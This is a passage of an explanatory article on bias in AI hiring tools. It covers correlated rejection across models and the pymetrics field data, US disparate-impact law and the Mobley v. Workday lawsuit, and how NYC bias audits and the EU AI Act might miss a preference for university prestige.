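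Using different language models may not restore that independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to make similar errors. They also simulated labour markets in which firms used the same model, models from one company, or a random selection of models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases also make some groups more likely than others to be rejected everywhere. It cites a 2025 study in which every model tested rejected some of the same people.

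#### Four million real applications

The best field evidence comes from a kind of hiring tool older than language models. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database did. The models were not given résumés, so they could not respond directly to a school or job title.

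Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. The average rejection rate was about 42 percent, so if the four decisions were independent, only about 3 percent of people would be rejected every time (0.42<sup>4</sup>). The researchers still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce when they compared more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation.

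Sometimes the cause was plainly mechanical. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and 42 models were used for positions at more than one company. An applicant who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score twice, but may have thought the applications were separate chances.

Applying more widely would have helped. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants who applied only to positions connected with their earlier choices needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

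Repeated rejection alone isn't evidence of unfairness, because careful employers deciding independently would often reject the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were. They point out that rejections in Kline and colleagues' résumé experiment matched what independent decisions would produce, but the invented applicants in that experiment were about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would make employers agree. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the repeated rejection came from employers sharing a vendor.

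### What American law protects

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over. These laws do not list school prestige or occupational background as protected grounds. An employer may generally prefer MIT graduates solely because of the school's prestige, as long as the preference is not a cover for discrimination on a protected ground and does not have an unlawful disparate impact.

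A neutral practice has a disparate impact when it disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer people. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma requirement excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, because the company could not show that a diploma was related to doing the job. A preference for famous universities could be unlawful for the same reason, and a penalty for foreign ones could lead to a claim of national origin discrimination.

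In 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which called disparate-impact liability into question. Bommasani and colleagues consider its future effect unclear. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

States are adding their own rules. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

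#### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the first major test of whether applicants can sue the company that makes the screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used Workday. Some of the rejections arrived within hours. The plaintiffs argue that Morehouse College on Mobley's résumé could have revealed his race, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes.

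Judge Rita Lin has allowed disparate impact claims to proceed but rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate. In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined.

On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims. The ruling lets plaintiffs use California law even for applicants and jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. It also lets them pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Status markers such as a school or job title could also act as proxies for a protected trait. The ruling did not certify a class or find that Workday had discriminated.

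The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September. Workday opposed it on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective. The company says employers make the decisions and there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same results from employers that had not enabled the disputed features. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

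Laboratory results are hard to apply to a lawsuit such as Mobley's. The chat models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured applicants linked to Morehouse, the college Mobley attended. Workday's tools may behave quite differently, and only records of how they scored real applicants could show whether they do.

### Would required audits detect a preference for prestige?

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Auditors calculate each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. They must compare sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of these, but they don't have to compare graduates of different universities.

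A preference for prestige would therefore show up only through its effect on those groups. Suppose 30 percent of White applicants and 10 percent of Black applicants attended a famous university, and a model uses no other information.

| Famous university: pass rate | Other universities: pass rate | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
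| 60 percent | 40 percent | 46 percent | 42 percent | 0.91 |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 22 percent | 14 percent | 0.64 |

Under the "four-fifths rule" that federal agencies use, a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. Only the second model would fail this test, even though the first favours famous universities by half. If both groups attended famous universities equally often, the ratio would be 1 no matter how strongly a model preferred those universities.

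#### Averages that hide sorting

Pooling different jobs can hide a racial gap. Suppose a tool recommends 60 percent of White applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants for finance jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, both groups have an overall rate of 45 percent. This is the pattern to expect from a model that matches lower-status groups with lower-status jobs, as models did with speakers of African American English.

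Pooling positions hid adverse impact in the pymetrics data. Across all positions, the tool recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions. Those positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. The city's example calculation appears to merge all of a vendor's data, so the researchers recommend auditing each position separately.

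Their figures may also show some sorting by status. Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 29 of 197 positions in management, business and finance, and computing (15 percent), but in 5 of 105 in sales and office support (5 percent). More than half of the positions had no occupational code, and adverse impact is easier to detect in positions with more applicants, so the difference is only a reason to investigate further.

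#### Enforcement and the European rules

Employers can often avoid the New York audit by deciding that the law does not cover their tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found weaknesses in the city's enforcement.

The European Union's AI Act covers more of the process. It classifies AI that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. The 2024 text applies these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as recruitment until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the original date may not hold. The Act also requires providers to design these systems so that human overseers can understand the risk of trusting them too much. But in the University of Washington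 experiment, even people who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them.

Neither law requires changing the university or employer on real applications and scoring them again, which would be the most direct test for a preference for prestige. At the price Anzenberg and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, rescoring 10,000 applications would cost about $105.

### The missing field experiment

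Each available field study covers part of the path from a model's score to a job. The pymetrics study has real applicants and many employers, but its algorithms assessed how applicants played games, and its records don't show whom employers hired. Anzenberg and colleagues gave real résumés to language models, but the models' scores didn't affect what happened to those candidates.

*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to testing actual hiring. In two experiments, finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. The AI ratings improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least evidence. Without these ratings, employers would have the most reason to rely on a school's name when judging junior candidates, so AI could reduce the influence of status as well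 as spread it. However, passing a final interview shows only that an employer liked the candidate and doesn't measure job performance.

A vendor could measure the effect of status by hiding the names of universities and past employers from its model for a random half of applications, then recording who got interviews and offers. To find out whether the names were useful evidence, employers would also have to hire some applicants with low scores and compare their later work with that of other hires.

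Few vendors have an incentive to give researchers this kind of access. The agreement with pymetrics gave the company no power to edit or veto the research, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.
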